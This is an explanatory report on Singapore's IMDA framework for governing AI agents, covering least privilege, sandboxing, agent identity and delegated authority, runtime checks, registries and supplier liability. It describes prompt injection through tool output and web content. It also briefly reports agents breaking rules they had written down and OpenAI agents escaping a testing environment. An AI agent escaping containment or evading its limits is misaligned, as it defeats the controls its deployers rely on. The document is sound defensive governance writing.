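IMDA recommends setting limits at the design stage on an agent's tools and data, its autonomy, and the damage it can do when it malfunctions. All three limits were already in version 1.0.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. To apply it, a deployer lists what each step of the task must read or change and withholds access to everything else. The clinic's reminder agent needs names, contact details and appointment times, but not diagnoses, which it cannot reveal if it has no access to them. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the whole web because it already has the latest software documentation. Dividing agents by function also limits access, since an agent that handles IT requests does not need HR files.

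A list of permitted tools is often too coarse. Khoo and colleagues point out that a single GitHub connection can let an agent both read proposed code changes and commit changes. The deployer has to set permissions for each action, such as reading without writing, and attach them to a particular agent's identity. Combining permissions can also create dangers that none of them poses alone. The clinic may need agents to read patient records and send email, but an agent that does both can leak a record. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if the first cannot pass arbitrary material to the second.

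Stability Solutions, a company based in the US and Singapore that builds blockchain infrastructure, limits its external agent much more strictly than its internal ones. Its internal system, L3, has 26 agents with access to as much company information as possible. The external agent, Howard, answers outsiders' questions about L3 and the company. It has a separate memory containing only information that L3's agents selected. Employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them, and the company added guardrails against disclosing secrets.

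The separate memory is potentially the strongest of these controls, because Howard cannot reveal information it never received. But L3's agents, which can see nearly everything, decide what goes into that memory, so the boundary depends on their judgement. The company expects to stop vetting messages by hand as Howard becomes safer and more reliable. IMDA's account does not give the number of attacks the vetting has caught, which would be useful to know before ending it.

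### Procedures that narrow autonomy

For work that follows a known process, IMDA advises deployers to constrain the agent to the steps in a standard operating procedure (SOP). This limits what the agent decides but not what it can access. IMDA cites a framework for SOP-driven agents from Grab, the Singapore-based ride-hailing company.

A deployer can put the steps of a procedure in the prompt or build them into software. At the clinic, software could use the model to extract the requested date from a patient's message, search the calendar itself, and then use the model to phrase an offer. The software would change the booking only after the patient had accepted a free slot. The model might misread the date, but it could not skip the patient's confirmation or cancel someone else's appointment to make room. If the steps were only in the prompt, the model could do either.

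Fixed steps work badly when a case doesn't fit them. For example, a sequence written for moving one appointment cannot handle a patient who wants to move two that have to take place on the same day. The software then needs a way to pass the case to a person. If the deployer can specify every step and decision in advance, it has little reason to use an agent.

OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses this kind of procedure at its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore. Agents there help staff write memos explaining the source of a customer's wealth. The agents extract the relevant information from tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft the memo and check it. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they cannot approve a customer or make a credit or risk decision. People review the work after the agents have assessed the documents,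 and again before anyone relies on the memo.

This arrangement rules out one serious failure, an agent accepting a customer on its own authority, but it protects less against a misleading draft. If an agent overlooks a document, the reviewer may not notice the omission in a well-written memo. The bank wanted more complete and consistent analysis with less manual work, but the case study contains no measurements of progress on these goals.

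### Containment and a way to stop the agent

Containment limits the damage when other controls fail. IMDA recommends running agents in self-contained environments with limited access to networks and data, especially for risky work such as executing code. A coding agent, for example, can work on a copy of a project inside a sandbox that holds no passwords and has no internet connection. If it deletes every file, the company discards the copy and starts again. The code becomes dangerous only when someone moves it into a live system, so the company has to check it first.

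A sandbox may have flaws. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. IMDA therefore also advises deployers to prepare ways of taking an agent offline. These should work without the agent's cooperation. An administrator can stop the program or cancel its access to other systems, whereas a message asking the agent to stop is a prompt-layer control, which the agent may not follow. The deployer also has to plan for unfinished work. If the clinic stops its agent after it has cancelled an old booking but before it has made the new one, the patient has no appointment.

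The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency and, by default, confines agents built into vendors' products to those products. For instance, an agent in one vendor's HR software could not act in another vendor's finance system. MSD reasons that vendors test agents within their own platforms but may not have tested every action that crosses between platforms. The default also protects MSD against some vendor mistakes that it cannot detect. For its own agents, MSD is building software that enforces policy on their actions as they run, and it intends to have this in place before allowing the higher levels of autonomy.

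### Controls on plans, tools and messages

IMDA also lists sample controls for the parts of an agent. For planning, a deployer can prompt the agent to check whether its plan follows the user's instructions, or to summarise its understanding and ask for clarification before it starts. The deployer can also log the plan for the user to verify. A summary is an easy way to catch a misunderstanding. If a patient writes "next Friday" and the agent replies with a date, the patient can correct a wrong date before the agent acts.

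The first two of these are prompt-layer controls, which IMDA elsewhere treats as second best. A plan is text, so ordinary software has trouble judging whether it matches what the user meant. A self-check can also identify a problem without preventing it. Most of the agents in Lee and colleagues' sample wrote down the rule and then broke it. Reflection is better suited to correcting misunderstandings than to enforcing a limit the agent has a reason to evade.

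Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company that makes compliance software, built a stricter form of self-review. Its TracyAI agent answers long security questionnaires by searching a company's policies, evidence and past answers. A second model checks whether each answer addresses the question, matches the evidence and contains no invented claims. Automated scores separately measure qualities such as how faithful the answer is to its sources. The agent revises any answer that fails, but the software ends the run if the answer has not passed both reviews within three rounds.

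The stopping rule prevents the agent from revising indefinitely, but it cannot catch an error that both reviews miss. During development, the agent had also used expired documents, so Cyber Sierra organised its documents by version, expiry date and topic, and had software, rather than the agent, select only current and relevant ones. According to the company, TracyAI reduced a task that took more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a large financial institution in Hong Kong. The case study gives no error rate for the finished answers.

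Controls on tools are easier to enforce. IMDA recommends tools that accept only strict input formats. The clinic's booking tool might require a valid booking number, a date within the next six months and a time from the list of free slots, and reject anything else. This stops malformed calls and many hallucinated ones, but the tool will still accept a valid booking number that belongs to the wrong patient. IMDA advises against letting agents write to tables in sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it. When someone has to enter a password or an access key, the agent should hand control to the user.

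IMDA recommends running code in a sandbox and letting agents connect only to trusted servers on a list when they use MCP, the protocol that connects agents to outside tools. Version 1.5 adds that MCP can serve as a governance layer because it sits between an agent and the company's systems. A deployer can filter sensitive data there and log every exchange. These controls only cover traffic that passes through MCP, so an agent that can also open a browser or run commands can bypass them.

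An approved server can still contain unsafe content. The clinic may trust its calendar supplier completely, but the calendar includes notes written by strangers. Khoo and colleagues therefore advise deployers to treat all tool output as untrusted and to validate it.

In version 1.5, IMDA added two controls on interactions between agents. Agents should exchange structured messages instead of free text, and deployers should limit the memory that agents share. For example, if the agent that reads patients' requests can pass only a booking number and a date to the agent that changes bookings, it cannot pass on an attacker's hidden instruction. A field for "other comments" could still carry that instruction. Limits on shared memory prevent one agent from storing a false or malicious statement where every other agent will read it.

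Version 1.5 also introduces runtime controls, which intervene while the agent works. The simplest is a rate cap. If the clinic's agent normally sends 40 emails an hour, the clinic might cap it at 60. If the agent then tried to email all 4,000 patients, it would reach at most 60 in the first hour, giving staff time to respond to an alert. A rate cap would not stop a single harmful email, so the clinic also needs validation, which checks the content of an input or response before the system acts on it.

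### Matching controls to capabilities

IMDA offers its controls as illustrations and refers deployers to two fuller lists, CSA's addendum and GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. The GovTech framework separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks that come with particular capabilities. It defines 13 capabilities, including searching the internet, running code and making business transactions. Khoo and colleagues, who developed it, prefer to analyse capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same thing and new ones appear constantly. A company that has rules for internet search does not need new rules each time it changes its search provider.

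The framework ranks controls by importance. A deployer must adopt Level 0 controls as written and should adopt or adapt those at Level 1, while Level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. Some examples from the draft list are:

| Capability | Example of a risk | Level 0 controls | Level 1 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | Prompt injection from a malicious website | Use structured search tools instead of scraping pages; scan inputs for attacks | Filter web content before it enters the prompt |
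| Running code | Vulnerable or malicious code | Use an isolated environment with no network access by default; ban specified commands | Monitor running time and memory use |
| Managing files and data | Accidental deletion | Keep earlier versions or make deletion reversible | Withhold write access unless strictly necessary; require human approval for destructive changes |
| Business transactions | Unauthorised payments | None specific to transactions | Require the user's confirmation; let the agent propose a payment and a separate system execute it |
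| Computer use | Prompt injection through the screen | Make it possible to interrupt the agent immediately | Restrict the agent to safe and trusted resources |

The ranking doesn't always match IMDA's preference for system-level controls. One Level 0 control puts markers around untrusted text and instructs the model to treat it only as data, which relies on the model to comply. Withholding write access, which software can enforce, is only at Level 1.

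To use the framework, a team lists its agent's capabilities, identifies the associated risks and scores each from one to five for impact and for likelihood. It must then address every risk that reaches the organisation's thresholds on both scales. Khoo and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical agents. A research assistant that searches the web and writes reports has 38 applicable risks, of which ten reach the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Those ten lead to 17 controls. A coding agent that can build and deploy simple web apps has 48 risks, of which 25 reach the thresholds when the one for likelihood is lowered to 3. The counts are unreliable, since the draft register in the same paper contains only 46 risks, but the examples show how the method gives a more capable agent more safeguards.

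Requiring a risk to reach both thresholds can leave out severe but less likely risks. Under the research assistant's settings, a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would need no specific control, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would. A deployer concerned about rare disasters could multiply the two scores or set a separate rule for the highest impacts. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. A team can use it to identify which controls to consider, but not to estimate how much risk those controls remove.

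### What tight limits cost

Every limit blocks some useful actions along with harmful ones. Stability Solutions gives its internal agents broad access because it uses them to coordinate departments. For example, if engineers are planning an upgrade, L3 can warn them that the upgrade might disrupt a marketing campaign. An agent restricted to engineering files could not give that warning. MSD's boundaries similarly prevent a vendor's agent from doing tasks that span several products, unless MSD makes an exception.

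GovTech ran into these drawbacks when it introduced coding assistants for its own developers in October 2025. It initially barred the assistants from connecting to any MCP server, which cut them off from outside tools. It then tried a system that let developers reach approved servers from inside a sandbox, but developers had to set up complex local environments and GovTech had to host its own infrastructure. GovTech later simplified the system by using the sandboxes already built into the coding tools, and a managed gateway where one was available.

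It also found that restricting an agent's access can let it do more without approval. Developers could choose to run the assistant's commands in a sandbox provided by their computer's operating system. The sandbox limited the assistant's access to the rest of the computer, so it could run some commands without asking each time, and users were interrupted less often. For many deployers, this may be better than giving an agent wide access and asking a person to approve everything it does.

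A deployer can estimate how much legitimate work a limit prevents by reviewing the calls it blocks. If nearly all of them were legitimate, the rule is probably too broad, although it may still be worth keeping if the rare harmful call would be catastrophic. The clinic might find that its agent often fails to email patients who have recently changed their address. It could then give staff a quick way to verify new addresses. Letting the agent write to any address would save the same time, but it would also reopen the route the attacker used.

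## Giving each agent an identity and a bounded authority

An access rule works only if the software enforcing it can tell which agent is calling and for whom. Ordinary logins often don't provide this information. When a customer gives an agent her bank password, the bank cannot distinguish the agent's login from her own. On 19 November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, advised consumers not to share login details with agents. *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports Chia as saying that a financial institution does not know whether such an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following its instructions.

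IMDA recommends that organisations extend their existing identity management for staff to include agents. Identity management covers authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what that person or agent may do.

### Why existing logins fit agents badly

Most systems give each account fixed permissions. A receptionist at the clinic may be able to change any booking at any time, which is reasonable for someone who does it all day. An agent helping her may need permission to change Tuesday's bookings for only twenty minutes, and perhaps should lose it sooner if it reads a message from a stranger. IMDA says agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the context, the risk and the task.

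Login systems are also designed for one person per account. If an agent works for both the receptionist and a doctor, the clinic can give it its own account with enough access for both jobs, or let it use theirs. If it uses the doctor's account, the log may show that she changed a record she never opened. The problem gets worse when an agent with a large job starts several sub-agents, which may start more. If they all use the same account, nobody can tell from the log which of them deleted a file.

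OAuth, a widely used standard, solves part of the problem by letting a person give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. The person logs in to the service and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the application sends with each request. Tokens usually expire. IMDA mentions integrating OAuth 2.1 into MCP as one solution under development. The clinic's calendar server could then refuse calls from any agent without a valid token, and the clinic could cancel one agent's token without changing anyone's password.

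A typical OAuth token carries permissions as broad as "read and change the calendar", which stay the same until it expires. If an agent passes an ordinary token to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can usually use it with the same permissions. OAuth therefore removes the need to share a password but does less to address fixed permissions and delegation. Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud have extended their corporate identity systems to agents, and other developers are working on decentralised identity and on access rules that change as an agent works.

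### IMDA's interim rules

Until better standards exist, IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which others can verify cryptographically. Typically, the software running the agent signs requests with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. The key should stay outside the text the model reads, since an agent can leak anything in that text.

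The deployer should tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option establishes accountability only if the chain of supervising agents ends with a person or department. The deployer should also record the capacity in which the agent acts. The clinic's agent might send reminders every night on its own and move bookings during the day for a particular receptionist. If it emails the wrong patient, the clinic needs to know whether it was acting on its own or for the receptionist.

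Finally, a central system should issue all agent identities and keep a record of them and their permissions. This helps prevent agent sprawl. If the clinic tries an agent for a month and then forgets about it, the agent's access may remain valid for years, and the record gives someone a chance to notice and remove it.

An agent's authority should be narrow in scope, limited to a period or session, and non-transferable. By default, the agent should have the least privilege its task requires, with a defined way to request more. People should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves, and the organisation should record what each person has delegated. For agents bought from vendors, IMDA suggests asking for a separate identity token for each agent, access keys with a limited scope, and logs of tool calls. A deployer that cannot get these features should consider another product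 or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

A verified identity does not make an agent's behaviour safe. If an attacker hijacks the clinic's agent with a prompt injection, the agent keeps its real identity, and its signature on a harmful request is still valid. The identity helps the clinic find out afterwards which agent acted, while the limits on the agent's authority determine how much damage it could do.

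### How one user's permissions limit an agent

The limit on delegation can be written as a relation between sets. Let *A* be the set of actions the agent may take, *U* the set its authorising user may take, and *T* the set the task requires. Then:

*A* ⊆ *U* ∩ *T*

An agent must be limited to actions that the user is allowed to take and that the task requires. IMDA gives the first limit as a rule of thumb, and the second follows from the principle of least privilege.

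The clinic might give its receptionist and doctor these permissions:

| Permission | Receptionist | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Yes | Yes |
| Read contact details | Yes | Yes |
| Change bookings | Yes | No |
| Issue invoices | Yes | No |
| Read diagnoses | No | Yes |

Suppose the receptionist asks the agent to move all of Tuesday's patients to Wednesday. The task requires the first three permissions in the table, and she has all three, so the agent gets them. The agent cannot issue invoices, because the task doesn't require that. It also cannot read diagnoses, because the receptionist isn't allowed to read them.

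The user's permissions are an upper limit on the agent's and may be much too broad for it. Organisations often give employees broad access and rely on their judgement, or their fear of being caught, to prevent misuse. A bank customer is entitled to send her entire savings to a stranger, so the relation would allow her agent to do the same if *T* included payments of any size. The task has to specify amounts and recipients as well as types of action.

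The relation also assumes that systems enforce the limits on what the user may do. In the Australian gym case, the user presumably had no right to remove someone else from a waitlist, but a weakness in the booking system let the agent do it anyway. A narrower token would not have helped if the system failed to check it.

### Two users and their sub-agents

Now suppose the doctor will be away for a week, and the clinic wants an agent to work out which of her patients can safely wait and move their appointments. The agent would need to read diagnoses and change bookings. The doctor can do only the first and the receptionist only the second, so neither can authorise the whole task.

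Giving the agent every permission that either person has (the union) would let it finish the job, but the receptionist could then get any patient's diagnosis from it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Giving the agent only the permissions that both people have (the intersection) is safer, but it could then read only the calendar and contact details.

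The clinic could split the task instead. The agent would first act for the doctor, reading the diagnoses and drafting a list of patients who can wait. Once the doctor has checked the list, the agent would use it to move the appointments, this time acting for the receptionist. Each step stays within one person's permissions, and the log records whose authority the agent used.

Even with this arrangement, the receptionist may infer that the patients missing from the list have more serious conditions, and the doctor has to decide whether that is acceptable. The agent also needs a separate memory for each user. Otherwise, it may repeat a diagnosis from the doctor's session to the receptionist without calling the tool that she isn't allowed to use. IMDA's rule of thumb covers a single authorising user and does not settle such cases, though IMDA identifies agents with several users as a gap in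 current systems.

The same relation can apply to sub-agents, so each sub-agent's permissions should lie within those of the agent that started it and expire no later. Because IMDA advises against transferable authority, the clinic's identity system should issue each sub-agent its own, narrower token. However, if an agent that may spend up to $1,000 starts five sub-agents with the same limit, together they can spend $5,000 even though each stays within the original permission. The deployer therefore has to divide the budget among them or check every payment against a shared total.

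### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides data privacy infrastructure, applies several of these ideas to its own monthly payroll. Its agent automates a process that includes calculating pay and government-mandated contributions, validating expense claims, checking account details and paying salaries. IMDA's case study describes four controls.

1. **A credential for each pay cycle.** Before the cycle begins, the human resources director issues a signed digital authorisation. It specifies which employee records the agent can access, the contribution rates, the rules for expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. The ceiling is the base salary bill plus a buffer.
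2. **Personal data kept out of the agent's context.** Identity numbers, salaries and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of computer hardware that isolates data from other software. Sensitive calculations take place there. The agent receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons why an item needs attention.
3. **Checks enforced in hardware.** Every action passes through the protected environment, which compares it with the credential. It blocks and logs anything outside the agreed limits, whether the cause is a mistake or an attack.
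4. **A tamper-evident record.** The system writes each step, including blocked actions, to a cryptographically verifiable log for use in investigations.

The credential limits both scope and time. Suppose base salaries come to $400,000 and the director allows a 5% buffer. The agent then can't transfer more than $420,000 that month, even if an error adds a zero to someone's pay. A smaller error could still fit under the ceiling. If the agent accepted a false expense claim of $300, it would pass the check as long as the category was eligible and the amount was within the cap. And if the director entered the wrong contribution rate, the hardware would enforce it.

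The second control gives stronger protection, because the agent has no personal data to leak. The log makes it hard for anyone to alter the history unnoticed, but it doesn't show whether a payment was correct. The account comes from the vendor, Terminal 3, which has a commercial interest in this technology. The case study includes no independent test and no figures for how many wrong payments the system has blocked.

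### The November 2026 debate

Terminal 3 can define its agent's authority because it controls the whole process, but a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent lacks that control. On 4 November 2026, Tin Pei Ling, a Member of Parliament, proposed a national digital identity infrastructure for agents, including a registry where different parties could verify an agent's identity and mandate. According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), Tin argued that agents act on people's behalf and can no longer be treated as machines that people operate, so they need to be identifiable and accountable.

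Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, supported the aims but did not commit to a registry. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports her saying that confidence in an agent depends on knowing who it is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. The government wants agents to work across platforms without creating "walled gardens". It plans to work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether shared infrastructure, such as a national registry, may eventually be needed.

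Lau pointed to an internal registry that GovTech is developing so that public agencies can track their agents and the officers responsible for them. The registry is similar to the central catalogue that IMDA recommends, and is easier to build than a national one because the government controls the agencies that would use it. MAS and IMDA are working on how to identify agents across organisations.

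### Runtime safeguards in finance

MAS developed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with financial institutions and technology companies and published it on 3 July 2026. SAFR adds a check between an agent's decision to act and the action. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so financial institutions are not required to follow it.

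Fintech News Singapore describes four components: the agent's identity, a store of the institution's controls, a "disposition engine" that decides what happens to each proposed action, and a tamper-evident audit log. The engine can approve an action, reject it, send it to a person, or let it proceed and flag it for monitoring. For example, if a customer authorises an agent to pay household bills of up to $300 each, a bank might approve a usual electricity bill of $120, allow but flag one of $290, ask the customer about one of $320, and reject a transfer to a person she has never paid.

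An institution can build SAFR into the agent, which then produces a record to be checked before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway seems safer if the agent might skip the check, because it doesn't rely on the agent to submit its actions. A built-in version can offer similar protection if the payment system rejects any action without an approved record. Mastercard, Visa, OCBC, Manulife and other companies have provided examples of SAFR's use in areas such as payments and wealth management.

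In November MAS announced a "know your agent" protocol as part of SAFR's next phase. Goh reports that a bank would use it to learn who an agent is, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, and its origin and reliability. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent a dedicated secure channel, so customers would not need to share passwords. MAS will also set up a sandbox for agents that use digital money. In one use case, an agent will manage a company's cash under a mandate set by the company, and the bank will decide on what terms to accept each instruction.

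### Using domain names to verify agents

IMDA is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to explore whether the Domain Name System (DNS) can help identify agents across platforms. DNS translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. CircleID's *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery* points out that domain names have served as an identity layer for internet applications for over thirty years.

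*Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, describes competing proposals for identifying AI agents through the internet's domain name system (DNS). In one, Groundmark, an agent signs its request and its operator publishes the matching public key in the domain's DNS record. The recipient looks up the key and checks the signature. A security extension to DNS protects the record from tampering, and a separate identity service confirms the operator's details and must disclose how it checked them. Verisign proposes new types of DNS record that would list an agent's capabilities and how to connect to it. DNSid, from the domain company Identity Digital, is designed to keep an agent's identity traceable to a responsible organisation even when its keys or the domain's owner change.

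The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, held a special session on the subject in July, but this had not yet led to a working group when the article appeared.

DNS would give agents an identity that works across borders without a new central database. But anyone, including a fraudster, can register a domain, so a valid signature shows only that a request came from the holder of a key linked to that domain. Because DNS records are public, they are also a poor place to store a customer's spending limit. A bank would still need a separate, private way to confirm what the customer had authorised.

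### For and against a national registry

A registry could save businesses from making separate arrangements with every supplier of agents. If 50 shops each had to recognise agents from 20 suppliers, they might need 1,000 arrangements, while a shared registry would need only 70 connections. A common technical standard could have much the same benefit, but a registry would add an authority that checks whether the operator named in a record exists and can be held to account. It could also give everyone one place to learn that an agent had lost its authorisation. Small firms would benefit most, since they are least able to check these things themselves.

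Registering agents is difficult in practice mainly because they are numerous and often short-lived. A sub-agent may exist for a few seconds, so registering each one would be slow and nearly useless. Many agents that deal with Singaporean businesses will come from abroad, where operators may have no reason to register. Fraudsters would avoid the registry or use stolen identities. Businesses could refuse all unregistered agents, but this would make registration compulsory in practice and shut out legitimate foreign customers.

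A central record of who uses which agents, and for what, would also threaten privacy and attract attackers. And people might mistake registration for a sign of quality, although registered agents can still hallucinate or be manipulated by prompt injection.

Most of these objections are weaker against a registry that lists accountable operators instead of individual agents. There are fewer operators than agents, and they change less often. Each operator could issue short-lived credentials to its own agents and sub-agents. The customer's mandate would be included in each request, so the registry would not have to store it. The registry would still depend on other countries recognising it, or on Singapore recognising theirs.

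The government has good reason not to choose a technical proposal while several are still competing. But waiting is also risky, because Visa, Google and other companies are already developing their own arrangements for agents that shop and pay. If businesses adopt these before a common standard exists, Singapore may get the walled gardens that both Tin and Lau want to avoid.

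## Dividing responsibility among teams and suppliers

An agent's identity record can show which agent made a payment and on whose behalf, but someone still has to answer for the payment. Under IMDA's principle, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. AsiaOne reports that Lau told Parliament in the November debate, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." An agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

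Responsibility is harder to assign for an agent than for ordinary software, where someone wrote the rules and usually someone approved them. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so it may take a harmful step that nobody approved or even considered. Several companies may also have supplied parts of the agent, and each can blame the others. IMDA therefore advises deployers to settle who is responsible for what, both among their own teams and with their suppliers, before anything goes wrong. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes the same basic advice in version 1.0 of the framework.

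### Who supplies what

Suppose an online shop rents an agent from a small software company to look up orders and send refunds. The software company built the agent on a platform such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, used a model from a developer such as OpenAI, and connected the agent to a payment-records tool run by another business.

Each of these companies controls something different. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on meetings of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, includes a working list of what each one controls:

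| Role | Mainly controls | Usually doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety testing and the model's built-in safeguards | How others adapt and use the model |
| Platform provider | Terms of use, platform security and which models and apps it hosts | What agents people build on the platform |
| System provider | The agent's design, tools, instructions and guardrails | How the deployer uses the agent, and the quality of the deployer's data |
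| Tool provider | The tool's code, security and access rules | When and why an agent calls the tool |
| Deployer | The use case, permissions, human oversight and staff policies | Design flaws in a purchased agent; tool outages |
| End user | Requests to the agent, and any approvals assigned to the user | Design flaws; tool outages |

In version 1.5, IMDA separated platform providers from system providers. This matters to the shop because the software company chose the payment-records tool and decided how the agent would use it, while the platform provider may not know the refund agent exists.

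One organisation can hold several roles. When Dayos used its own product to build an agent for its internal IT requests, it was the platform provider, system provider and deployer, and the only other parties were its model and tool suppliers. The shop is only a deployer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes agents like the shop's as joint products of the platform and the business customer, neither of which can fully see or control what the other contributes.

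### Duties inside the organisation

IMDA suggests how a deployer might divide the work among four groups. Senior decision makers set the goals for using agents, the permitted uses, the limits on data access, and the procedures for managing risk and escalating problems. Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards, provide secure templates for product teams to adapt, and attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. Users, meaning staff who rely on an agent's work, follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults.

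At the shop, the directors might decide that the agent can refund up to $200 without approval. The product team would build that limit into the software, the cybersecurity team would try to trick the agent into exceeding it, and support staff would report refunds that looked odd.

IMDA's division is illustrative and leaves some gaps for the deployer to fill. None of the four groups is assigned to negotiate with suppliers. Cybersecurity teams respond to security incidents, which don't include a refund that goes wrong because of bad data, so the shop also needs to decide who investigates ordinary mistakes and who may switch the agent off at the weekend. In a company of ten, one person may have to design the agent, test it and approve its release. That person's checks won't be independent, and writing down the roles will only make this visible.

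### How PwC Singapore divides the work

The most complete internal allocation in the framework is PwC Singapore's, for its report-drafting agents, which work from standard templates. PwC assigns four sets of duties:

- **The use case owner** confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need and suits its purpose. The owner remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it.
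- **The Technology Risk Management Team** helps assess security, compliance and other risks, and advises on controls over models, tools, access rights and data sources.
- **The AI Factory**, which developed the system, designs and maintains it, including its prompts and guardrails. It also watches for changes in the underlying model and manages updates.
- **End users and subject specialists** check drafts for accuracy, completeness and consistency with the firm's methods, then correct and approve them before anyone relies on them.

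Suppose a draft cites a regulation that no longer applies. The reviewer should have caught it. If the error began after a model update, the AI Factory should find out why its checks missed the change. The use case owner is accountable for the whole system, so the teams can't keep referring the complaint to one another. But if the error came from an outdated template, it is less clear who is responsible. PwC says it keeps the templates current, yet none of the four sets of duties explicitly includes updating them.

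Making the AI Factory responsible for model changes is sensible, since a person who reads one draft at a time is unlikely to notice that the model has become slightly worse at summarising. The allocation still depends heavily on the final reviewers, and the case study has no figures on how many errors they catch. Report drafting is also a fairly easy case, because a person reads the work before it has any effect, whereas the shop's agent sends money before anyone checks its work.

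### What to ask of suppliers

IMDA advises deployers to set out each party's obligations clearly in their contracts with outside suppliers, particularly on security, performance and data protection. The shop's contract might require the software company to report a security breach within a day, guarantee a minimum accuracy for order lookups, and never train models on customers' messages. If the supplier won't agree to such terms, IMDA says the deployer should reconsider whether the deployment fits its tolerance for risk.

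A contract is of limited use if the deployer can't see what the agent is doing. IMDA warns that it can be hard to tell what information a vendor's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data. Besides limited access keys and tool-call logs, it recommends asking the vendor for disclosures about the agent's capabilities and data handling. Tool-call logs also help settle responsibility, because a record of what a tool returned and what the agent did next is often the only way to tell a supplier's error from the deployer's.

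If no supplier offers these features, the deployer can build the agent itself or narrow the task. The shop could let the agent prepare refunds and have an employee send them. That would take some staff time but wouldn't require the supplier's cooperation.

Many suppliers disclose little. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. The survey covers public information up to the end of 2025, so some suppliers may tell paying customers more.

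Standard contracts also tend to favour the supplier. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents from nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently made users responsible for correctness, safety and legal compliance. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid. Cursor and Replit required users to cover some of the provider's losses. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over its models' output, unless they had switched off or ignored relevant safety features.

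Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar problems in business software. Suppliers often provide agents "as is", cap their liability at the fees paid and exclude lost profits, which a faulty agent is likely to cause. Older contracts may give the customer no right to see logs or get help with an investigation. The firm advises customers to negotiate on valuable or custom-built systems and, where they can't, to keep agents away from high-stakes decisions. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that large, sophisticated customers are pushing for performance warranties and audit rights, and that the balance is slowly shifting in their favour despite resistance from vendors. A small shop will probably have to accept the standard terms or do without the product.

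### Following a wrong refund through the chain

Now suppose the company behind the payment-records tool releases a faulty update on a Friday night. When the shop's agent looks up which account paid for an order, the tool returns the account from the previous lookup. By Monday, the agent has sent 400 refunds, totaling $60,000, to the wrong people.

The framework is clearest about the shop's responsibility to its customers. The shop deployed the agent, so it has to put things right and can't tell customers to pursue a tool provider they have never heard of. The legal position is probably much the same, since the shop still owes the refunds. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that a statement on English law similarly concludes that a business can't escape legal responsibility for false information merely because a chatbot produced it. The shop can ask the 400 recipients to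 return the money, but some of them may have spent it.

The suggested internal roles also help the shop work out what its own people missed. The directors allowed refunds over a weekend when nobody was on duty. The product team didn't compare the tool's answers with the shop's own order records and had no alert for a run of refunds to unfamiliar accounts. The mistake started with the tool provider, but either the comparison or the alert could have made the loss much smaller.

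In the framework, IMDA tells deployers to clarify obligations in contracts but does not say how the companies could fairly divide the $60,000 loss. If the shop pays the software company $500 a month and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the shop can recover at most $6,000, a tenth of its loss, even if it proves a breach. The shop may have no contract with the tool provider, and ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

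The shop could still sue the tool provider for negligence. It would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a loss that was not too remote. IMDA's working group considered tool providers responsible for making their tools work correctly, which would help the shop. It would also help that the fault lies in ordinary code, which an expert can examine if the provider hands it over. The shop's log of tool calls would show the wrong account numbers that the tool returned. The duty of care is less certain, because the shop and the provider may have had no direct relationship.

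Even if the shop won, a court might reduce its damages because of its own carelessness. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers chaired by a senior judge, addressed this in a non-binding statement on English law in July 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel gave the example of a user who fails to intervene when errors first appear. Leaving a refund agent unattended all weekend might also count as carelessness.

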